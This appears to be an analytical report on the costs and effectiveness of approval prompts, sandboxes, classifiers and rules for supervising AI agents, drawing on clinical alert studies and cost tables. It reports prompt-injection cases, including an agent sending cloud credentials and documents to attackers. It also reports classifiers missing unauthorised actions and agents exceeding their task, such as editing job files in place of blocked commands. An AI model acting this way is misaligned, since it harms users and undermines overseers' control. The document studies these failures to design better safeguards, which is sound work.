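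Hospitals have collected more detailed evidence. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may show an alert that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes, which the doctor can follow or override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for these alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient visit.

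Estimates of how fast attention declines vary widely. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, a reviewer would fall from 17% to 5% in three or four requests, whereas Anthropic's testers took dozens. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which nurses in UK hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The review notes that the study relied partly on self-reports from a single period, so it can't establish that the alerts were the cause.

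Override rates can also mislead. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts, or about 92%. But in about 60% of the overrides, the doctors said they would act on the advice, either by monitoring the patient as recommended (33%, the most common reason) or by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%). *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review of the demands that hospital software places on nurses, warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. It recommends tracking the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

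Clinical alerts most resemble agents' confirmation requests in the effect of false alarms. Both interrupt people repeatedly in a similar format, usually about something harmless, and people can dismiss either with one click. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss important alerts.

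One hospital in the 2025 review showed doctors an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% were clinically insignificant, or about 12 insignificant alerts for each significant one. The hospital replaced the system with a more selective version that showed 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily. Even when the invented team's agent asks only about outward calls, reviewers see 19 harmless requests for each unwanted one, which is a worse ratio than in the system the hospital replaced.

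Confirmation requests differ from clinical alerts in what triggers them. A clinical alert appears when something specific may be wrong, so a doctor who dismisses it is disagreeing with a warning. Most confirmation requests appear because an action belongs to a certain category, and approving them is normally right. A high approval rate for confirmation requests is therefore even weaker evidence of inattention than a high override rate for clinical alerts.

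The doctor also chose the prescription and knows the patient, whereas a person supervising an agent is judging a choice that something else made, often after many steps they didn't watch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that developers have to judge both what an operation would do and whether it fits the task they delegated. This makes careful review slower for agents than for drug alerts, and may be one reason the testers did badly even when fresh. Clinical research gives good reason to expect attention to fall as requests multiply, but a deployer can't take a catch rate from it.

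### What each caught action costs the team

A deployer can combine the cost of requests and the catch rate into one figure:

**attention cost per caught action = cost per request / (b · c)**

The invented team pays $1.50 per request and has two unwanted outward calls a day. Suppose one person reviews all the requests, starts fresh each morning and meets the unwanted calls at random points in the day. The table compares Turan's simulated reviewer, with a capacity of 25, with a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, who catches 17% of unwanted actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that.

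| Reviewer | Requests a day | Unwanted actions caught a day | Attention cost per caught action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's model | 40 | 1.88 | $32 |
| Turan's model | 400 | 0.58 | $1,038 |
| Like Anthropic's testers | 40 | 0.34 | $176 |
| Like Anthropic's testers | 400 | 0.13 | $4,615 |

The two reviewers differ greatly in how much they catch, but both catch fewer than half as many unwanted actions when the agent asks for confirmation ten times as often. The extra 360 requests are about file changes that the team can easily reverse, so they tire the reviewer without including anything worth catching. They would not be justified however much harm a wrong email or booking could do.

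With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, the 40 requests are worth the attention they take only if an unwanted outward call does more than $176 of damage on average. False blocks raise that threshold. If the reviewer wrongly refused 1% of the 38 harmless requests, the agent would lose a useful action about every two and a half days, slightly more often than the reviewer caught an unwanted one.

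## Choosing cheaper forms of caution

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and those who had already answered many requests did worst. Deployers therefore have good reason to ask people for approval less often and to make the remaining requests easier to judge. Restricting what the agent can access is a sensible first step, because restrictions work even when nobody is paying attention.

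### Limiting where the agent can act

A sandbox stops a program from reaching anything outside set limits. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands write inside the project folder but denies them network access by default. Commands that stay within those limits need no approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

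The 84% figure measures only avoided interruptions, but fixed limits can also stop harm that a reviewer would miss. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of its steps told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compared the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the user, but blocking outgoing traffic would still have stopped the transfer.

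Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A harmless download fails until someone permits the site. Claude Code now reduces this work by having the agent list the sites each command needs. An automated check reviews the list and allows access to those sites for that command only.

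Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. The company later moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

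A sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands, while its file tools and connected services run directly on the user's computer. Allowing access to a website can also permit more than a deployer expects. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

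Sandboxing suits work that stays on one machine. If the hypothetical team's agent asked before all 400 daily changes, confining it to a project folder could eliminate the 360 requests about local files. The other 40 requests would remain, because those actions have to reach outside the sandbox to be useful. The team can still restrict the tools used for them, for example by letting the email tool send messages only to existing customers. Cowork has a similar option for folders, which lets the agent read and write files but not delete them.

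### Reviewing a plan or a finished batch

The team could also keep a person in charge but ask them to make fewer, larger decisions. Wang and colleagues give the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Reviewing the plan can stop a mistaken approach before the agent spends time on it. Reviewing the finished code can reveal side effects that weren't in the plan, but too late to prevent irreversible ones.

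A plan limits the agent only if something checks later actions against it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a 2026 paper on automated laboratories, describes an agent that runs experiments on an instrument. Before a series of experiments begins, a scientist approves a card listing the sample wells the agent may use, the objective, the budget and the method. The software then checks every submission against those limits without further input from the scientist.

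Most office plans are too vague for software to check an agent's actions against them. "Tell customers about the delay" doesn't specify whom the agent may email, but if the plan named twelve recipients and included an approved text, software could check each message. In Claude Code, approving a plan normally starts either auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, or manual review of each edit, so the user's choice determines how closely the later work is checked.

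*Waypoint* (2026) tested a tool for commenting on and editing coding agents' plans in detail. Across 32 sessions, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 minutes with an ordinary plan mode. Participants examined only parts of the plans in both cases. These times include the agent's own revisions. If a person were occupied throughout, a review would cost $27 with the tool and about $12 without it. At $1.50 per confirmation request, the ordinary review saves money only if it replaces more than eight requests.

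Batches save time mainly by reducing interruptions. Suppose that for each of the team's 40 requests, a reviewer spends 20 seconds reading and 40 seconds switching to and from other work. Handling them one at a time takes 40 minutes. In four batches of ten, the reading still takes about 13 minutes, but the switching takes under three. The daily cost falls from $60 to $24, a saving of 90 cents per request.

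The saving depends on whether the actions can wait. With a batch every two hours, an average request would wait about an hour. That matters little for a routine outgoing email, but the $200 booking from the earlier example would lose about $57 of its expected value. So the team should batch emails with no deadline and handle bookings as they arrive.

### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (the automated check in Anthropic's tester study) decides whether to allow any action that could do serious damage. Tools that only read or search run without this check. So do edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services go to the classifier.

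The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, a slower step examines the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on real calls by its employees, on real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unwanted actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
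|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step reviews only the actions the filter blocks, so it can release actions but can't catch any the filter missed. It released about 810 harmless calls from the first set and five or six unwanted actions from the second. The 17% miss rate is rough, because nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

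Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's explanations and the tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

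#### Turning a refusal into a retry

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent's call returns the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not work around the block. A false block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A check can be stricter when the agent can find another way after being blocked. Suppose a check blocks 5% of correct $200 bookings. If every block is final, the average loss is $10 per correct booking. If the agent finds an equally good alternative nine times out of ten, the loss is only $1. Anthropic says Claude usually finds another way but doesn't give a success rate, and some actions, such as a reply to a particular customer, may have no substitute.

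Retries could even make the reasoning step not worth using. In the booking example, where 2% of bookings are wrong and each wrong one does $5,000 of harm, the step is worth using only if a false block costs more than about $131. A false block costs $200 if it is final, so the step is justified. If retries succeed nine times out of ten, a false block costs about $20, and the fast filter alone would do better. Anthropic's error rates come mostly from coding, so a team that handles bookings would need its own figures. Still, the calculation shows why the same classifier settings won't suit every action.

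Retries also give a bad action more chances to get through. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of slipping past the classifier, an agent that kept trying would have about a 43% chance of getting a bad action through before the third block stopped it. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier evaluates much the same facts each time, so the 43% figure only illustrates how quickly a modest miss rate can grow.

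#### Why classifiers miss unwanted actions

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Many of their tasks used vague requests. In one, the agent was told to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but not whose files it could delete. The three products' classifiers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They also blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so on these tasks their decisions were little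 help in telling the two apart.

The classifiers often lacked the information they needed. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only one person's files in one part of the project. They had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

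| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its classifier gave different results for the same 24 actions when run again. With so few actions, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the improvement is large for all three products. The added sentences contained the rules that defined a correct answer, so ordinary users, who can't anticipate every case, will probably see smaller gains.

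Switching to a stronger model was much less effective. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning step, which the software treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

When the agents started over with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A sentence telling an agent whom it may email or which records it may change therefore looks like one of the least burdensome precautions available.

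#### Auto mode in production

Among the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual approval sessions. The sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. "Serious" meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level.

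Some of that gap could arise because users choose different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, so they could show more harm even if manual review is no worse at preventing it. How Anthropic's systems flag sessions could also matter. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, auto mode will have more flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which lowers its percentage.

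The productivity figures have similar weaknesses. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests. Adopters may already have been the heaviest users, or may have had work that was easy to delegate. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would give better evidence, and random assignment would be better still.

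Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is expected from a mode that removes most prompts, but it helps when nobody is available to answer them. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had stopped for approval at 10:15, it might have sat idle for most of the night.

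At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions included a block. The company presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At the measured false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

#### Objections and current defaults

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, and he would like more independent evidence. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files it needs, but the download is really a program that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise this, and prefers to keep agents away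 from data and tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test attacks of this general kind, which use hidden instructions to try to take over the agent. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models, and the result provides little evidence about the classifier. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier initially missed 12% of artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved it, the rate fell to 7%.

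When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the 17% miss rate could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode makes the most sense for a deployer whose realistic alternative is bypass mode or a reviewer who has stopped reading what they approve.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, recent versions started terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users who had chosen another default kept it, and administrators could switch auto mode off. Sessions still started in manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules, and in automated runs with no person present. In those automated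 runs, Claude Code refused any call that needed approval unless the deployer had set up a rule or program to approve it.

The default rules fit a preference for reversible actions fairly closely. The classifier blocks releasing to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows ordinary work in the project folder and uploading changes to most of the project's branches.

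### Writing rules in advance

Users can also tell Claude in conversation not to do something, such as uploading code, and the classifier treats this as a reason to block the action. But the instruction can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation. A standing rule against the action doesn't have this problem and needs no judgement from a model. Engineers at Nuro, for example, forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it.

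Ting Yan tested whether people without a software background would protect themselves better by writing such rules. The study compared three ways of supervising the simulated day described earlier. One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

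The rules made people less safe. Ting Yan assigned the first participants at random, and among the 94 who met the study's criteria, the group with rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2 points). Later recruits all joined the group with rules, which had been smaller than the others. Including them reduced the gap to 20.1 points (8.1 to 32.1). The first comparison is less open to bias because it relies only on random assignment, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

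Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. When the agent asked about an overreaching action, people with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The study doesn't establish why. Having written rules may have made people feel protected, but the people whose rules triggered a request were also a selected group.

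Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people still had to spend time setting them up. Total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because people would write the rules only once.

It is hard to govern a broad category of actions with a single rule. A rule against spending money would stop an unwanted lounge pass, but it would also stop the airport ride the user had requested. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 that the user needed. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked nothing the user needed, since none of the requested tasks required that information, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one.

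Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Ting Yan built a system that assigns tools to categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

Rules are therefore most useful when they are narrow and decisive. A platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The invented team could permit booking confirmations to existing customers, forbid attachments to anyone else and keep "ask" for the remaining cases. For reversible actions, Ting Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If the user is away, the agent goes ahead when the countdown ends instead of waiting for confirmation.

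### Showing consequences in the request

The requests that remain can give the reviewer better information. Hossain and colleagues designed one that shows the user's original instructions, the exact action, the earlier steps that led to it and their combined effect. In the earlier auditor example, it would show that approval would send out raw invoice rows. The request leaves the reviewer to decide whether this breaks the user's instructions.

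The experiment described earlier, from November 2026, compared this design with three others over 960 decisions by 80 people.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
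| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two designs contained the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of organising those facts around their consequences. After adjustment for the type and order of tasks, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence design, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Stating the consequence probably helps, but 20 people per design is too few to rule out no effect.

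The consequence design didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such actions with each of the last two designs. A single statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files. The study also assumed that the statements were correct. The monitoring software that would have to produce them identified 89% of violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it, so a reviewer who trusts the statements could easily approve the rest.

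If the team replaced short descriptions with the consequence design and got the same results as the experiment, its 40 daily requests would take about 11 more minutes and cost $17 more. Reviewers would catch about 1.5 of the two unwanted actions a day instead of 0.9, but they would also refuse about two more harmless actions. The experiment probably exaggerates both changes, because half of its requests were unsafe. The extra refusals could also be due to chance, but the team should check whether its reviewers are refusing more harmless actions before it concludes that the new design is better.

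Automated reviewers can benefit much more. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that takes a snapshot and runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. Caper then gives a language model a short report of the files that changed and any connections the command attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

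They tested it on 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

| What the automated reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects instead of predicted ones | 7.8% | 1.0% |

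The reviewer could tell the two kinds of task apart when it was given observed effects, but predicted effects led it to treat everything as suspect. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They ran both with the same two models, neither of them Anthropic's. Auto mode would probably do better in ordinary use, because they built the test to include harm that a command's text doesn't reveal.

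Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the trial run added roughly half a second to each approved command. That is a small delay for avoiding most false blocks on local work. But the sandbox has to block network access, so the team could use Caper only for the scripts and shell commands among its 360 local changes, and not for its emails and bookings. The reviewer would have to judge those from a preview of the recipient, the contents and the price.

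## Comparing four policies on one day's work

The invented team's agent makes 400 changes a day, 360 to local files and 40 to things outside them. Two of those 40 are unwanted. If each unwanted change does $500 of harm, the team loses $1,000 a day with no caution. It could instead ask a person about all 400 changes, stage the local ones and ask about the other 40, or have a classifier check everything.

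### Measured and invented inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, outward calls and unwanted actions a day | 400, 40 and 2 | Invented |
| Harm per unwanted action | $500 | Invented |
| Staff time | $1.50 a minute | Invented |
| Time per request | 10 s for 400 requests, 30 s for 40 | Invented, but within or near the 8 to 39 s that people took in experiments |
| Batch review of local changes | 10 minutes | Invented |
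| Catch rate when asking about everything | 13.6% | Measured: average for Anthropic's testers |
| Catch rate when asking about 40 calls | 17% | Measured: the same testers early in a session |
| Catch rate for a more careful reviewer | 60% | Assumed |
| Classifier's catch rate | 89% or 83% | Measured: the testers' commands, or 52 real unwanted actions |
| Classifier's false block rate | 0.4% | Measured: 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees |

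The request times replace the earlier placeholder of one minute. They cover reading and answering but not getting back to other work, so they probably understate the cost of asking. The measured rates come from different people and tasks, mostly in coding, so large differences between the policies' totals are informative, but a difference of about $50 means little.

### The cost of each policy

The harm that remains is $1,000 multiplied by the share of unwanted actions that the check misses.

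| Policy | Staff time | Cost of that time | Caught | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | None | $0 | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ask about all 400 | 400 × 10 s = 67 min | $100 | 13.6% | $864 | $964 |
| Stage 360, ask about 40 | 10 min + 40 × 30 s = 30 min | $45 | 17% | $830 | $875 |
| The same, with a careful reviewer | 30 min | $45 | 60% | $400 | $445 |
| Classifier, higher catch rate | None for approvals | $0 | 89% | $110 | $110 |
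| Classifier, lower catch rate | None for approvals | $0 | 83% | $170 | $170 |

Asking about everything costs $100 of staff time and prevents $136 of harm, a net gain of only $36. Staging takes less staff time and catches slightly more unwanted actions, so with these inputs it is better than asking about everything, however much harm an unwanted action does.

The batch review accounts for a third of the staging policy's cost but brings no benefit in the table, because the example assigns no cost to mistakes in local files. In practice, there would be mistakes for the review to catch. When Wu and colleagues ran agents on the staging system YoloFS, the agents undid some of their own changes in 66 of 102 runs with hidden damage, but about 35% of the runs still ended in harm. However, the reviewer in the example has only ten minutes for 360 changes, less than two seconds each, and so could only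 skim a summary.

The 60% catch rate is probably optimistic. It matches what Ting Yan measured among people who had to approve each action, but 39% of the actions they reviewed were unwanted, compared with 5% of the team's outward calls.

The classifier's totals leave out its false blocks and running cost. At a rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block about 1.6 of the 398 harmless changes a day. Anthropic says the agent usually has to retry once after a false block. If each one took five minutes of someone's time instead, the daily cost would be $12. The Caper reviewer that Wu and colleagues tested cost $0.019 in model fees per coding task. Even if each of the 400 checks cost that much, running the classifier would cost $7.60 a day. Anthropic stopped charging for its classifier's extra usage on individual and team plans in August 2026.

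Together these costs add about $20, for a total of $130 at the higher catch rate or $190 at the lower one. People reviewing the 40 requests would have to catch roughly 86% to 92% of the unwanted actions to match those totals.

### How much harm justifies asking

A policy beats no caution when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs to run. The harm per unwanted action at which the two are equal is

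**break-even harm = daily cost of the policy / (unwanted actions a day × catch rate)**

Asking about everything breaks even at $100 / (2 × 0.136), or about $368. The staging policy breaks even at about $132, or $37.50 with the careful reviewer, and the classifier at around $11.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use the same principle to decide when to interrupt an agent. The expected loss avoided must at least equal the added cost, and it includes only the loss that a check would prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a simple model in which only unreviewed actions cause harm. In its most basic form, a deployer should review everything if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review. The team's expected harm is $2.50 per change, ten times the 25-cent cost of a ten-second review, so under this model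 the team should review everything. But a reviewer who catches 13.6% of unwanted actions prevents only 34 cents of harm per change, nine cents more than the review costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the reviewer's remaining errors in its rule for checking values that software has read from documents. With the team's numbers, that rule also gives $368. According to the paper, no single threshold suits items with different losses, review costs and reviewers, so the team should calculate the break-even separately for emails and bookings.

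### When other people bear part of the harm

So far the team has paid for all the harm. But if its agent sends one customer's details to another, much of the damage falls on the customer. A deployer who bears only part of the harm needs a larger total before asking pays:

**deployer's break-even harm = break-even harm / share of the harm the deployer bears**

If the team bears half, its break-even for asking about everything rises from $368 to about $735. Asking lowers both the team's cost and the total cost above $735, and raises both below $368. Between those figures, as with the example's $500, asking lowers the total cost but raises the team's own.

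| Policy | Cost to everyone | Cost to a team that bears half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No caution | $1,000 | $500 |
| Ask about all 400 | $964 | $532 |
| Stage 360, ask about 40 (17% caught) | $875 | $460 |
| Classifier (89% caught) | $130 | $75 |

Dropping the requests would save the team $32 a day and cost other people $68. The team could do this even after calculating its own costs accurately. Cheaper checks reduce the conflict. At $500 of harm, both staging and the classifier save the team money even when it bears only half of that harm.

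Economic models reach the same conclusion more generally. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers security breaches that also harm outsiders. In its model, a planner acting in everyone's interests would choose how widely to use AI and how well to defend it as a firm would if its own loss were proportionally larger. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, the planner counts the loss twice, which corresponds to the team bearing half the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as firms' liability for unchecked failures approaches zero, their spending on checks falls towards the minimum feasible level. Similarly, under the formula, a team that bore a tenth of the harm would find it worthwhile to ask about everything only if each unwanted action did at least about $3,700 of harm.

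These models don't measure how large the deployer's share is in practice. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim liability for such damage, which leaves the loss with the agents' users or the people the agents affect. Lawsuits, insurance requirements and harm to a company's reputation can move some of it back to the deployer.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. It uses catch rates of 17% for staging and 89% for the classifier, and includes the classifier's extra $20.

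| What changes | No caution | Ask about all 400 | Stage 360, ask about 40 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $964 | $875 | $130 |
| One unwanted action a week | $100 | $186 | $128 | $31 |
| Ten unwanted actions a day | $5,000 | $4,420 | $4,195 | $570 |
| Each request takes a minute | $1,000 | $1,464 | $905 | $130 |
| One reviewer tires over 400 requests | $1,000 | $1,035 | $875 | $130 |
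| Staff wait for full copies of the files | $1,000 | $964 | $891 | $130 |
| Classifier performs as in a stress test | $1,000 | $964 | $875 | $1,409 |

#### How often the agent goes wrong

If unwanted actions are rare, both policies that rely on people cost more than they save. At $500 of harm per unwanted action, asking about everything breaks even at about 1.5 unwanted actions a day, staging at about one every two days, and the classifier at only about one a month.

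Two a day may be far too many for a coding team. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. In about 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was lost effort and trust, and another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,870 sessions.

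That count covers only problems that developers raised in the conversation. The language model that graded the damage matched the experts' labels 64% of the time, so the rate is uncertain. An agent that emails customers all day also has more chances to do something permanent than one that edits code.

The wording of requests also affects how often an agent goes beyond its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It went beyond the task in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none with it. A team that starts writing vaguer instructions could therefore see many more unwanted actions without changing its agent.

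#### How well the checks work

The 13.6% catch rate makes the policy of asking about everything look better than it is. If one person tired as Anthropic's testers did, catching 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% in the other 350, the average would be 6.5%. Asking would then cost $35 a day more than no caution. Restoring the one-minute request time would have a larger effect, causing a loss of $464.

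The classifier's lead depends on the tasks resembling those in Anthropic's tests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old jobs when a colleague's jobs had similar names. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. At those rates it would leave the team with $810 of harm and about 79 false blocks a day. If each false block took five minutes of staff time, the total would be $1,409, more than having no check. If the agent always recovered from false blocks on its own, the total would be about $818.

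Ji and colleagues caution that their rates aren't comparable with those from ordinary use, because they designed the tasks to be difficult. The table's last row doesn't show whether people would do better either, because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. But one cause of the misses could affect the invented team. When the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data was missing, agents sometimes edited the file that recorded the jobs or data instead. Auto mode doesn't check edits to project files, so it missed all 51 unauthorised edits. If some of the team's 360 local files control live systems, the team should treat changes to those files as outward calls.

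#### How the team stages its files

The staging method makes much less difference. Even with Yan's full copying, the 11 minutes of machine time a day would cost only about $16 if someone waited throughout. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system that gives agents temporary copies of a project, took 6.28 milliseconds to copy a 1,000-file project with copy-on-write. At that speed, 360 copies would take just over two seconds.

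### A rare loss of $100,000

Suppose that on one day in 1,000, the agent also does something far worse, such as leaking a customer database, at a cost of $100,000. Assume that each check catches this action as often as it catches any other.

| Policy | Average cost per day | Chance of the loss in a 250-day year |
|---|---|---|
| No caution | $1,100 | 22% |
| Ask about all 400 | $1,050 | 19% |
| Stage 360, ask about 40 (17% caught) | $958 | 19% |
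| Classifier (89% caught) | $141 | 3% |

With no caution, the rare loss adds only $100 to the average daily cost, but when it happens it equals 100 days of ordinary harm. A short trial would therefore give the team the wrong figure for the true average, which is $1,100 a day. About 94% of 60-day trials would include no such loss and give an average of $1,000 a day. A trial that included one would give almost $2,700.

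Insurers therefore look at the worst outcomes separately. One measure Xu and colleagues use is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the ordinary harm is the same every day, the worst 50 days in 1,000 cost the team an average of $3,000 each with no caution and about $350 with the classifier. In their test on 1,000 real coding runs, checks that intervened only when the expected saving justified the cost reduced this measure by 72%. The losses in that test came from written rules, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims against agents.

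Future losses may also be larger than past ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most severe AI incidents are getting worse, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

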